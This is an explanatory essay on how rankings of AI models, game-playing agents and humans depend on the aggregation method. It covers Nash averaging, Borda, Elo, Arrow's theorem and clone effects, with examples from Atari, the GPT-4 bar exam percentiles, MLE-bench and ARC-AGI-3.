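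Small changes in the results can also cause large changes in the ratings. If A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and C beats A 50.1% of the time, all three tie. If C's win rate against A drops to 49.9%, A becomes the only choice at equilibrium, and the ratings of B and C depend only on their results against A. B falls from a tie for first to a clear last place, although its own results have not changed.

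Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge several of these limitations. They warn that the method is only as good as its data and takes control away from the user. They think it works best with a wide variety of agents and tasks.

The defence of Nash averaging is that people otherwise have to find redundant tasks by hand, and two tasks that look different may test the same skill. Nash averaging lets a tester include every available task without worrying about duplicates. Whether this is an advantage depends on why a task appears more than once. The repetition is useful information if 40 of 100 questions are about tax because 40% of the work is about tax, but not if someone uploaded the same question 40 times.

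### Equilibrium ratings for language models

The second possibility is a concern on sites where anyone can submit a question for two language models to answer. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) argues that voting rules protect at most against copies of models. Ignoring copies of a vote would go against the purpose of voting, which is to count how many voters want something.

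One game-theoretic method uses a game with three players. One player chooses a prompt, and the other two, the "king" and the "rebel", each choose a model. Whichever of these two chose the model that gives the better answer wins, but the rebel pays a penalty for choosing the same model as the king. The prompt player earns more when the prompt separates the two models clearly, so a question that every model fails is a poor choice.

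Liu and colleagues tested this with 17 models from the period and 500 prompts. A version of Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the answers, giving eight ratings for each pair of models on each prompt, or more than half a million in total. At first the equilibrium rankings were close to the Elo ranking, with a few models moving one or two places. They then added copies of prompts on which that Gemini model did badly. Its Elo rank had fallen considerably after 250 copies, but it stayed first in the equilibrium rankings even after 500.

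The stability is impressive, but the first-place result deserves less trust because the winner was also the judge and, as Liu and colleagues warn, may have preferred its own answers. They also note that the guarantee covers only exact copies, although near-copies had a gradual effect in their tests.

A three-player game is harder to solve than a two-player game. It can have many equilibria that give different ratings, and choosing the equilibrium that spreads weight most evenly no longer protects the ratings from duplicate options. For example, if one option appears nine times and another appears once, an even spread gives the first option 90% of the weight instead of half. Liu and colleagues therefore used a measure of evenness that treats similar options as one.

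*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids having to select a single equilibrium. It lets the players coordinate through a probability distribution over combinations of two models and a task. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player would gain on average by ignoring it and always making the same choice. A model's rating is the average change in a player's payoff from always choosing that model instead, which at equilibrium is never above zero.

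Many distributions meet this condition. The method finds one that makes the highest rating as low as possible, fixes the ratings at this limit, and repeats the process for the rest. Each step is a linear program, so a computer can solve it efficiently. Adding a copy of a model only repeats an existing condition, so it doesn't change the ratings.

This method can start from an ordinary table of scores. When models X and Y face a task, X's player receives X's score minus Y's, Y's player receives the negative of that, and the task player receives the size of the gap. Adding ten points to every score on a task therefore doesn't change the ratings, but doubling the scores could, so different tasks still need comparable units.

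Four models from 2024, one each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, tied for first across 18 tasks from LiveBench, a language-model benchmark. Each was strong on a different task. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well at generating code, for example, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at summarizing. Marris and colleagues think such models should share first place unless the tester makes further assumptions about which tasks matter. A tie makes sense for someone who can use several models, but someone who must pick one for everyday work still needs those assumptions.

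Marris and colleagues also applied the method to published Atari results for 20 entrants. Three learning agents tied for first, and the human ranked seventh, up from 18th by average normalized score. They attribute the rise to games that were difficult for the learning agents. The many games that reward fast reflexes had obscured this strength in the average.

Newer work no longer seeks a single ranking for all purposes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) groups people's votes by the language of the prompt and looks for a mix of models that performs as well as possible in the group where it does worst. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) estimates a different equilibrium for each context and judges the result by how much an opponent who knew the mix could gain against it.

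## Where humans stand among the machines

A human's rank among machines can depend heavily on the voting rule used. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* ranked a human, a random player and eight learning agents on 54 Atari games. The human finished first under two rules and seventh under five others.

### A human and eight agents on Atari

The agents' scores came from *Rainbow* (2017), which introduced an agent of that name. Seven of the eight agents, including Rainbow, are versions of DQN, a neural network that learns to predict how many points each action will lead to. The eighth, A3C, adjusts its choice of actions more directly. When the human was excluded from the ranking, Rainbow came first under all nine voting rules. A3C ranged from second to fifth depending on the rule, while the other agents stayed in the same order relative to one another.

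Here are the results for the human and Rainbow with all ten entrants included.

| Method | Human's place | Human's result | Rainbow's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1st | 19 games won | 11 games won |
| Single transferable vote | 1st | elected first | elected second |
| Approval of the top three | 3rd | 23 games | 38 games |
| Borda | 6th | 264 points | 384 points |
| Elo | 6th | 849 | 1,049 |
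| Copeland | 7th | beats 3 rivals | beats 9 rivals |
| Kemeny–Young, ranked pairs, Schulze, repeated maximal lotteries | 7th | above 3 rivals | above 9 rivals |

The human won the most games, 19, but finished second or third on only four others, according to the approval count. In the human's Borda score, the wins were worth 9 points each, or 171 in total, and the four second and third places were worth about 30. That leaves about two points per game for the other 31 games, an average of eighth place out of ten. The random player was nearly always last, so on a typical game in this group the human beat only the random player and one agent.

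To beat Rainbow head to head, the human had to outscore it on at least 28 of the 54 games, and 19 wins were not enough. The human lost to six of the agents and beat only Noisy DQN, the original DQN and the random player. The defeats were fairly narrow, since the published Borda and Kemeny–Young scores imply that, on average, the human finished ahead of each of the six agents on about 24 games and behind on about 30.

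The human led under plurality partly because the machines split their wins. Machines came first on 35 of the 54 games, but those wins were spread over six agents. The human's 19 first places were also enough to win a seat immediately under the single transferable vote, where an entrant needed 14 votes to win one of the three seats.

Plurality suits someone who can pick a different player for each game, because it counts the games on which the human is the best choice. Borda and Elo suit someone who wants to know how the human would do on a randomly chosen game against a randomly chosen rival. The human would win about 54% of the time, compared with 79% for Rainbow. Without the random player, which the human beat on every game, the human would win just under 49% of the time. The majority-based rules suit someone who has to choose between the human and a particular agent for all the games,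 as long as every game matters equally and the margins don't matter.

Nash averaging, which calculates its own task weights, produced a different ranking again, with the human in a four-way tie for first with Rainbow, A3C and Distributional DQN. About 40% of the weight went to Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which a player may need hundreds of actions to earn any points, and 39% went to Breakout.

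Similarly, Rofin and colleagues found that the human entry on the GLUE language benchmark ranked up to 13 places higher under a voting rule than by average score. It came second under the plurality and Dowdall rules because it had the best score on several tasks.

### Whose scores the human entry used

The voting study took its human scores from *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020), which labels them "Average Human". They probably aren't averages over many people, because the same figures appear in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), and some of them match the scores of a single professional games tester.

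*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) compared DQN with a hired human tester. The tester practised each game for about two hours, then played it about 20 times for up to five minutes each time. The tester could not pause or save, and played without sound because DQN had none. DQN used a separate network for each game, trained on about 38 days of play. The paper counted DQN as broadly human-level on a game if it reached 75% of the tester's score, with random play set at 0%. DQN did so on 29 of 49 games.

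*Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) lists the scores it credits to Mnih and colleagues, so we can compare the two sets of human figures.

| Game | Credited to Mnih and colleagues | Used in the voting study |
|---|---|---|
| Alien | 6,875.4 | 7,127.7 |
| Assault | 1,496.4 | 742.0 |
| Asterix | 8,503.3 | 8,503.3 |
| Asteroids | 13,156.7 | 47,388.7 |
| Atlantis | 29,028.1 | 29,028.1 |
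| Beam Rider | 5,774.7 | 16,926.5 |

The scores for Asterix and Atlantis are identical in both sets, down to the decimal, which would be very unlikely if different people had played. The second set therefore looks like a partial revision of the first.

The choice between the two human scores can change the human's rank. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives scores for five agents on Beam Rider, ranging from 8,627.5 to 30,276.5. The human beats three of these agents with the higher human score and none with the lower one. On Asteroids, the human beats all five agents with either score.

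The human and the agents may also have started their games differently. The voting study used agent scores from games that began at positions from human play. The human figures seem to belong with a different test, in which each game begins with a random period of inaction. The agents ranked the same under both tests, so the difference may not matter much. But the human lost to six agents by an average of only about six games, so different results on a few games could move the human up several places.

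### Replacing the tester with record holders

A professional tester with two hours of practice is probably better than most beginners, but far from the best human players. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) collected world records for 58 Atari games and proposed using them as the human baseline. On the usual scale, where the tester's score is 100%, the median world record was about 4,400%. Rainbow's reported median was about 200%, which looks superhuman compared with the tester but not with the record holders.

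They then tested their own improved version of Rainbow on a scale where 0% was random play and 100% was the human record. Its median score was 3.13%, and it beat the record on only four games. If each game counted as one vote and the record holder replaced the tester, the human would beat the agent by 54 games to four.

The time limit affected this result. Researchers often stop an Atari game after 5 or 30 minutes, but many records took hours of play. With a five-minute limit, the improved Rainbow beat no records and had a median of 2.61%. With 30 minutes, it beat one. In easy games such as Atlantis, an agent may never lose, so its score is roughly proportional to the time allowed. The ranking of agents that all reach the time limit can then depend on small, unimportant differences in score.

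Some of the agents' weaknesses came from their training. Researchers often limit each training reward to between −1 and 1, so that games with large scores don't destabilize learning. In Bowling, this made a strike worth no more than knocking down one pin, and the agent learned to knock down pins one by one.

World records also have problems as a baseline. They belong to many people, each playing a favourite game, so each agent is compared with a team of specialists. A record is also a player's best game, while Toromanoff and colleagues scored each agent by its average over 100 consecutive games. A fairer test of the best humans would average many games by each record holder. Records are still useful for checking a claim that an agent is better than any human, because a comparison with one tester cannot support that claim.

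### Newer Atari agents

The eight agents in the vote date from 2017 or earlier, so their results are weak evidence of how well game-playing agents do today. Agent57, which Badia and colleagues introduced in 2020, was the first learning agent to beat the usual human scores on all 57 games in the standard collection. It learns a range of strategies, from exploring widely to pursuing only points, and chooses among them as it trains.

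Adding Agent57 to the voting study would take away all 19 of the human's first places. Under plurality the human would fall from first place to a tie for last, but under the majority-based rules it would fall only from seventh to eighth. However, two of Agent57's leads over the human were smaller than the reported spread in its own scores. It led by 134 points in Skiing, where the spread was 608, and by about 10,000 in Private Eye, where the spread was nearly 30,000.

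Agent57 needed far more practice than any person could get. It reached its final results after 90 billion frames per game, or about 47 years of continuous play at normal speed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduced an agent called MEME that learned much more quickly. In Alien, where the human score is about 7,100, MEME scored about 83,700 after one billion frames, or a little over six months of play. Agent57 had reached only about 3,100 after the same amount of play.

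These results settle how the agents compare with the tester, but a stricter human standard could lead to a different conclusion. In 2021, *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* published records for all 57 games and argued that agents at the time were still far from superhuman.

### Percentiles and the bar exam

Testers can avoid relying on a single human by comparing a machine with a whole population, usually by reporting a percentile. A percentile is the share of a group that the machine outscored, so it depends on which group is used. In March 2023, for example, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, the licensing exam for lawyers in the United States.

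Eric Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, found that this figure seemed to be based on people who took the exam in February. Many of them were retaking it after failing the previous July, so they scored lower than test takers in general. Martínez estimated where the same GPT-4 score would rank in other groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
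| February test takers | about 90th percentile | – |
| July test takers | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time test takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row. Its score and the pass mark are enough to tell whether it could pass. The last row is more relevant for comparing it with qualified lawyers, although the exam tests only a small part of a lawyer's work. The essay results also matter for that comparison, because essays are closer to legal writing than multiple-choice questions are.

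A percentile has the same weakness as a leaderboard win rate, since both depend on who else takes part. But a leaderboard usually lists its entrants, while a percentile may be reported without describing the test takers.

### Standards for human baselines

In *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models. They found that many were not rigorous enough, or not described well enough, to support the comparisons people made with them.

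Their recommendations follow the stages of a study. Researchers should first decide which population to compare with the machine, such as the general public or working experts, and recruit enough people from it. Humans and machines should attempt the same items, with instructions as similar as possible. Researchers should also consider how pay, time limits and access to tools affect people's effort. They should then report the uncertainty in both the human and machine results, and publish enough detail for others to check the comparison.

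Testing people and machines under identical conditions is sometimes unfair. A person may need a readable screen and a break, while a language model must receive the screen's contents as text or an image. A study can still describe these differences and, where possible, test how much they affect the results.

The Atari baseline meets some of these standards. Mnih and colleagues described the tester's practice, playing time and equipment, and the tester used the same game emulator as the agents. But one professional tester can't represent the general public or show how much people differ. Later studies that copied the scores often left out the details. Readers of the voting study can't tell from the label "human" that the entry probably comes from one person with two hours of practice per game.

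### Machine-learning contests

Some benchmarks compare machines with people who competed for their own reasons. MLE-bench, which Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024, uses 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning models. An agent receives the contest's description and data, trains a model and submits its predictions. The agent's score is then compared with the contest's human leaderboard to determine where it would have placed and whether it would have earned a medal. A bronze medal usually requires finishing in the top 10% of a large contest or the top 40% of a small one.

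The best agent in the original study, OpenAI's o1-preview model with a harness called AIDE, earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the contests with one attempt at each, and in about 34% counting its best of eight attempts. These results are two years old, so they don't show the current level of AI.

Ranking agents on Kaggle leaderboards gives a very large human comparison group at little cost, and the people in it had reason to try hard. But they chose which contests to enter, so the competition can be stronger in some than in others, and the same medal can reflect different levels of skill. The agents normally had 24 hours per contest, while people often had weeks or months. Kaggle doesn't release the answers to most of its final tests, so OpenAI made new tests from the public data and compared the agents' scores with human scores earned on slightly different data.

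Medals also reduce each ranking to a few broad categories, so an agent that just misses bronze gets the same result as one that comes last. *MLE-Dojo*, a 2025 benchmark with more than 200 contests, instead reports roughly the share of the human leaderboard that an agent beats. This keeps more of the ranking, but each of the hundreds of casual entries in a popular contest counts as much as a serious one.

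Neither benchmark places a particular person in the overall ranking, because different people entered each contest. The benchmarks show how often an agent would do well against the entrants, but not whether it is better than a given expert across all the contests.

### Forecasting teams

The forecasting site Metaculus compares teams of people with teams of bots on the same questions about future events. In "FutureEval Summer 2026 Results", Ben Wilson (December 2026) reported that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, on questions that ran from May to August 2026. The gap had been similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

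The human entry is a team of experts, so the bots' tie with it is more impressive than a tie with typical members of the public would be. The best single bot might not tie with the best single forecaster, because combining forecasts can cancel out individual errors on both sides. A ranking would show that the professionals came first in the spring and the summer, as they had a year earlier, but not that their clear lead had become a tie.

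### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 short puzzle games that people, language models and reinforcement-learning agents can all play. It comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of how well machines learn new tasks. Each game shows a grid of coloured squares and offers a few actions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting.

According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the human baseline comes from 458 members of the public who took part in 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. They received about $130 each, plus $5 for every game they solved, though a later ARC Prize post gives the base pay as $115. Each person had one attempt at each game and had never seen it before. ARC Prize explained in an earlier post about the preview version that counting only first attempts measures how well people learn rather than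 how well they remember a game.

ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people solved each one. However, in the published results for the 25 public games, only 145 of 342 attempts (42%) solved the whole game. All ten people who tried the easiest game solved it, but only two of 14 solved the hardest.

The score also takes efficiency into account. For each level that an entrant completes, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the formula

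level score = (human baseline actions / entrant's actions)²

If the human baseline is 30 actions, a model that takes 40 scores about 0.56, and one that takes 60 scores 0.25. ARC Prize caps the score for a level at 1.15, so one very good level can't make up for many bad ones. Later levels count for more, because each level's weight is its number in the game. A player who completes only the first six levels of an eight-level game can score at most 21/36, or 58%, on that game. The total score is the average over all the games.

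The Decoder reported that when ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, its human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize soon switched to the median player on each level because a single lucky run had too much influence. This can change a model's score on an individual level a lot. If the second-best person took 20 actions and the median person took 30, a model that took 40 would score 0.56 instead of 0.25. But overall scores rose by only about half a percentage point, perhaps because models at the time failed most levels.

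The median covers only the people who completed the level. On the last level of a hard game, that may be two people out of 14, in which case the slower player's result counts as the median. A 100% "human" score therefore means completing every level at the pace of a typical successful player. An ordinary participant, who failed more than half of the games, would probably score well below 100%.

Language models improved very quickly on this benchmark.

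| Month in 2026 | Model | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | ARC Prize's harness | 0.51% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's harness | 7.78% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | 100% |

The first two scores appear in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the next two in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize), and the last in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

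The harness made a large difference to the models' scores. With the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that these two features tripled GPT-5.6's scores. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the new settings. Eight of the 11 people who tried that game had solved it.

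ARC Prize now reports results from both the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same simple setup, and the Provider Adapter, which lets each model use the features its developer built for it. The Provider Adapter is arguably the closer match to human conditions, since people remember what they were thinking a minute ago.

Other harnesses differ more from the test that people took. Zeng and colleagues had language models write each game's rules as a program, test it and use it to plan. This raised scores on the public games to about 99%. But if a first run scored below 80, the researchers reran the game with another model or setting and kept the better score. The people had only one attempt and couldn't write programs.

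With the Provider Adapter and its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra also did well on individual levels, taking fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of them. It would easily win a ranking that treated each level as a vote between the two. The comparison counts only actions that change the game, so thinking longer doesn't lower either side's score. Comparing speed or cost would require a different measure, such as the human completion times used in some other evaluations.

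Reinforcement-learning agents have played ARC-AGI-3 too. StochasticGoose, from the company Tufa Labs, won a preview contest in 2025. It used a small neural network to learn, as it played, which actions would change the screen. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs also won the 2026 contest, with a score of 72.56%, and that the winning programs can run without an internet connection, so they don't depend on a commercial model such as GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra scored lower than that with the Standard harness and higher with the Provider Adapter. But the contest was separate from the tests of commercial models, so these scores alone don't establish which of the two programs ranks higher.

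## Why the order can change when an entrant is added or removed

Suppose a human and a language model, B, take five tests, and the human does better on three. With only two entrants, the Borda count gives one point per win, so the human leads 3 to 2. B's developer then enters C, a weaker version of B that ranks immediately below B on every test.

| Entrant | Place on three tests | Place on the other two | Borda score without C | Borda score with C |
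|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1st | 3rd | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 2 | 7 |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | – | 2 |

B now leads the human 7 to 6, although neither has taken another test. The human still beats B on three of the five tests, and beats C on the same three, so a rule based on head-to-head majorities would keep the human first.

C gives B a point on every test, because B always finishes above it, but gives the human a point on only three. Each weaker copy therefore narrows the human's lead by one point for every test that the human loses. If the human won nine tests out of ten, B would draw level with eight copies and take the lead with the ninth. The same would happen with average rank, mean win rate and Elo, which all order these entrants as Borda does. (Nash averaging resists exact copies, but a new entrant can still change its task weights.)

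### Families of models

A ranking usually includes several language models from the same company but only one human entry. In Stanford CRFM's leaderboard for long inputs, ten of the eleven models shared a company with at least one other model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) covers 243 models from 42 providers on Chatbot Arena, an average of nearly six each. If the tester in the example also entered a less practised person who finished just below the original human on every test, the original human would lead again, by 11 to 9.

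A new entrant changes the Borda gap between two others only if one of them beats it more often than the other does. On the long-input leaderboard, GPT-4.1 nano scored below both GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on all five tests, so under Borda it would have added five points to each. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat GPT-4.1 mini on three of the five tests, so it would have led in a Borda count of those two alone. With Amazon Nova Premier and Palmyra X5 added, GPT-4.1 mini would have led by 9 points to 8.5. Stanford CRFM ranked these models by mean score, so the problem didn't arise.

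Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, produced a similar reversal with programs that classify time series, such as sensor readings. They took published accuracies on 108 data sets and simulated weaker versions of two programs, DrCIF and TS-CHIEF, by blending their accuracies with those of a less accurate program. When the comparison included the weakened TS-CHIEF, the real DrCIF had a worse average rank than the real TS-CHIEF. When they replaced the weakened TS-CHIEF with the weakened DrCIF, the real DrCIF ranked ahead of the real TS-CHIEF, and the difference between the two became statistically significant.

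A researcher could skew a ranking through the choice of entrants without meaning to. Benavoli and colleagues point out that someone presenting a new algorithm may compare it with an existing one and with several weaker versions of the new one. Including those versions makes the new algorithm look better against the existing one.

### Arrow's theorem

A different way of combining the rankings can't solve the problem completely. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with at least three entrants and two voters, no rule for turning rankings into an overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

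- It produces a ranking, possibly with ties, from any set of votes.
- If every vote places X above Y, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of X and Y depends only on how each vote orders X and Y. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No single vote always decides the order of every pair, whatever the other votes are.

Zhang and Hardt (2024) restate the theorem for benchmarks in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*. In their version, independence means that the order of two models must not change when other models are added or removed.

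The conflict can appear with just three tests, even if the rule treats all tests alike and all entrants alike. If two tests place one entrant above another and the third places them the other way round, independence allows the rule to use only those three orderings to rank the pair. The rule must therefore settle every such split in the same way. Either the entrant placed higher by two tests always wins, the other entrant always wins, or the two always tie.

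If the rule orders each pair of entrants as most tests do, it can fail to produce a ranking. When three tests rank the entrants X > Y > Z, Y > Z > X and Z > X > Y, two of the three put X above Y, two put Y above Z and two put Z above X, which forms a cycle. If the rule follows the minority instead, the same tests produce the reverse cycle.

The remaining possibility is that a two-to-one split counts as a tie. Suppose three tests rank the entrants X > Z > Y, X > Y > Z and Z > X > Y. X and Z split these tests two to one, as do Z and Y, so both pairs tie. X and Y must therefore tie too, but all three tests place X above Y. Arrow's full proof shows that giving the tests unequal influence doesn't solve the problem unless one test has all the influence.

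Each voting rule either violates independence or sometimes fails to produce a ranking. Borda violates independence, while pairwise majority satisfies it but can produce a cycle. Ranked pairs, Schulze, Kemeny–Young and minimax turn a cycle into a ranking, but violate independence as a result. In the earlier example with 11 votes, all four rank the entrants C > A > B, although B beats C by 6 to 5. If A withdraws, B moves ahead of C.

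The theorem applies only to rules that use nothing but rankings, so averaging scores on a fixed scale escapes it.

### Diverse tests and unstable rankings

Arrow's theorem shows that reversals are possible, but not how large they are in practice. Zhang and Hardt measured their size on 11 benchmarks that rank models by win rate, including three from HELM and seven from HEIM, a similar project for models that generate images. They ranked the top fifth of the models against one another, then searched the remaining models for the set that would change this order the most when added.

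On more than half of the benchmarks, adding such a set moved at least one top model by half the length of the ranking or more. On one HEIM benchmark for image aesthetics, it reversed 40% of the pairs among the top fifth of models. That fifth had only about five models, so about four of ten pairs were reversed.

The order was generally less stable on benchmarks whose tasks disagreed more. The correlation between disagreement and the share of reversed pairs was 0.61, although Zhang and Hardt had to estimate some missing scores to measure disagreement. The clone example shows why the two are correlated. B could overtake the human only because the tests disagreed. If the human had beaten B on every test, the human would have scored more Borda points on each one, whoever else took part.

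They also studied seven benchmarks that average scores, where adding a model doesn't change the order of the others. In these, they replaced some of the correct answers in a task with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task without changing their expected order, so it has the same effect as giving the task less weight in the average. The more a benchmark's tasks disagreed about how to rank the models, the more the overall order could change, with a correlation of 0.96. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had six very different tasks, the most damaging mix of noise reversed the order of 54% of pairs of models. On SuperGLUE, whose tasks are more alike, it reversed 12%.

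All these figures are close to worst cases. The search chose lower-ranked models for how much they would disrupt the ranking, and the noise could replace 99% of a task's answers. Ordinary additions to a leaderboard probably disrupt it less. But the trade-off still matters when ranking people, language models and game-playing agents together, because tests that suit such different entrants are likely to produce very different rankings.

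### Cycles and reversals on HELM MMLU

Gordienko and colleagues looked for both problems in HELM's MMLU leaderboard, where the voters are metrics such as accuracy and running time, not separate benchmarks. Stanford CRFM introduced the leaderboard in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), so the models are now old, but the effects don't depend on their age.

Pairwise majority produced a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects, but a subject counted if even one of its roughly 35,000 combinations of three models and three metrics produced a cycle.

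Cycles were much less common in a separate analysis of 83 smaller sets of three to nine models each. Across all combinations of models, metrics and subjects, pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings of the same size. It did so 81% of the time when one metric measured accuracy and two measured efficiency.

Ranking models by their average rank avoids cycles, but adding a model can still reverse the order of two others. For each of 57 subjects, Gordienko and colleagues ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, then added one more model. In 44 of the subjects, this reversed the order of at least one pair among the original 15.

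In high school world history, one of these subjects, Claude 3 Opus ranked third, Qwen1.5 fourth and GPT-3.5 fifth. The new entrant, a version of Llama 2, was less accurate than all 15 original models but faster than Claude 3 Opus. After it was added, Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth, and Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5 each moved up one place.

### Single-peaked rankings

Arrow's theorem assumes that a rule must work for any set of votes, but real votes may follow a pattern that rules out cycles. The economist Duncan Black described one such pattern, single-peaked votes, in 1948. Votes are single-peaked if we can arrange the entrants along a line so that, in every vote, entrants on either side of the top-ranked one rank lower the further they are from it.

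Gordienko and colleagues give an example from the MMLU subject "human aging". Of three models, a November 2023 version of GPT-4 (GPT-4-1106-Preview) was the most accurate and GPT-3.5 was the fastest. An older version of GPT-4 gave the shortest answers and came second in both accuracy and speed. If the older GPT-4 is placed between the other two on the line, all three votes are single-peaked. It also beats each of the others by two votes to one.

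With an odd number of single-peaked votes, some entrant always beats every other entrant by majority. To find it, we mark the entrant each vote ranks first on the line and call the middle one M. A majority of votes have their first choice at M or to its left, and all of these rank M above every entrant to its right. The same argument works for entrants on M's left, so M beats them all. If we remove M and keep repeating the argument with the remaining entrants, we get a full ranking with no cycles.

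Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. In 1,426 of them (41%), the votes were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. Most of the failures came from mixing different kinds of metric.

| Metrics | Combinations | Single-peaked in all 57 subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 415 | 411 (99%) |
| At least one efficiency metric | 3,071 | 1,015 (33%) |

The four accuracy metrics are close variants of one another, so their agreement isn't surprising. Votes are also less often single-peaked when more models are compared. With three metrics, the votes in a single subject were single-peaked 93% of the time for three models, but 23% for nine.

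The study did not include people or game-playing agents. In the earlier example of six text tests and four games, the human always comes second, so the votes are single-peaked if we place the human between the language model and the game agent. Adding one test on which the human finished last would change that. When votes are single-peaked, only the two entrants at the ends of the line can finish last, so the votes can't be single-peaked if three different entrants each come last on some test. This would probably happen in a mixed field with dozens of benchmarks.

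Votes that are not single-peaked don't always produce a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues also compared seven classification programs on 80 data sets from OpenML, a public repository, treating accuracy and two measures of running time as the voters. The votes were not single-peaked on any data set, but pairwise majority still gave a consistent ranking on 40 of them. On another 21, one program beat all the others even though there was no full ranking.

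Single-peaked votes also don't prevent Borda's order from changing when an entrant is added or removed. The votes in the clone example are single-peaked, with B between the human and C, and Borda still reverses the order of the human and B.

### Testing only two entrants at a time

Benavoli and colleagues recommend comparing two entrants with a test that ignores all the others. The usual follow-up to the Friedman test, which *MARS* (2026) still describes as widely adopted, compares average ranks, so the other entrants can affect the result. In one example, Benavoli and colleagues used it to compare two versions of the naive Bayes classifier on 54 data sets, together with two of five other programs. The difference between the two versions was significant with seven of the ten possible pairs of other programs and not significant with the other three.

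They suggest two replacements: the sign test, which counts how many data sets each program wins, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also takes into account which wins were larger. The Wilcoxon test showed a clear difference between the two classifiers regardless of which others were included in the comparison.

The Wilcoxon test compares the size of a win on one benchmark with the size of a win on another, so it's hard to justify for a mixture of exams and video games. The sign test uses only the order on each benchmark, but it requires many benchmarks. With five, even beating another entrant on all of them isn't significant at the usual 5% level, because one or the other of two equal entrants would win all five about 6% of the time.

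Other entrants can also affect the result through the correction for multiple comparisons. Researchers who test many pairs set a stricter threshold for each, to avoid finding differences by chance. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues show that adding entrants can change which pairs pass the threshold, even when each test uses only two entrants' results. They prefer to publish a table of head-to-head results and order the entrants by a measure that doesn't depend on which others are included.

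### Rules that resist clones

Ranked pairs, Schulze and maximal lotteries would all keep the human first in the clone example. They are a good choice when a developer enters near-identical versions of one model, but their guarantee applies only to clones. A smaller version of the model is not a clone if it beats the human on some tests where the larger version loses. An unrelated entrant can also change the order of two others by creating or breaking a cycle.

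Changing the rule may also make another kind of manipulation easier. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training data for the model to top a leaderboard. They assumed that training on a task would put the model first on that task and leave its other results unchanged.

BIG-Bench Hard has 24 difficult reasoning tasks. Among 4,507 models ranked on them, the median model needed to come first on 22 tasks to top the ranking under mean win rate, 13 under the average score and 12 under pairwise majority. Pairwise majority is easier to exploit because a model that comes first on half the tasks can't lose to any other model. Under mean win rate, that model still loses thousands of comparisons if it does poorly on the remaining tasks.

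The calculation didn't let developers enter extra models, and mean win rate is vulnerable when they can. A leaderboard that limits the number of entries per company but can't inspect the companies' training data might reasonably keep mean win rate. A leaderboard that accepts unlimited entries and keeps its test questions secret has more reason to choose a clone-resistant rule.

### A fixed reference field

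A publisher can also compare every entrant with the same fixed set of opponents. Adding a new model then doesn't change the other entrants' win rates, so their order stays the same.

The choice of opponents still affects the ranking. If C were the only opponent in the clone example, B would win all five comparisons and the human would win three, so B would rank first. A reference field also becomes outdated once several models beat every opponent on every test, because it can't rank those models against each other. The publisher then has to choose a new field and recalculate the results.

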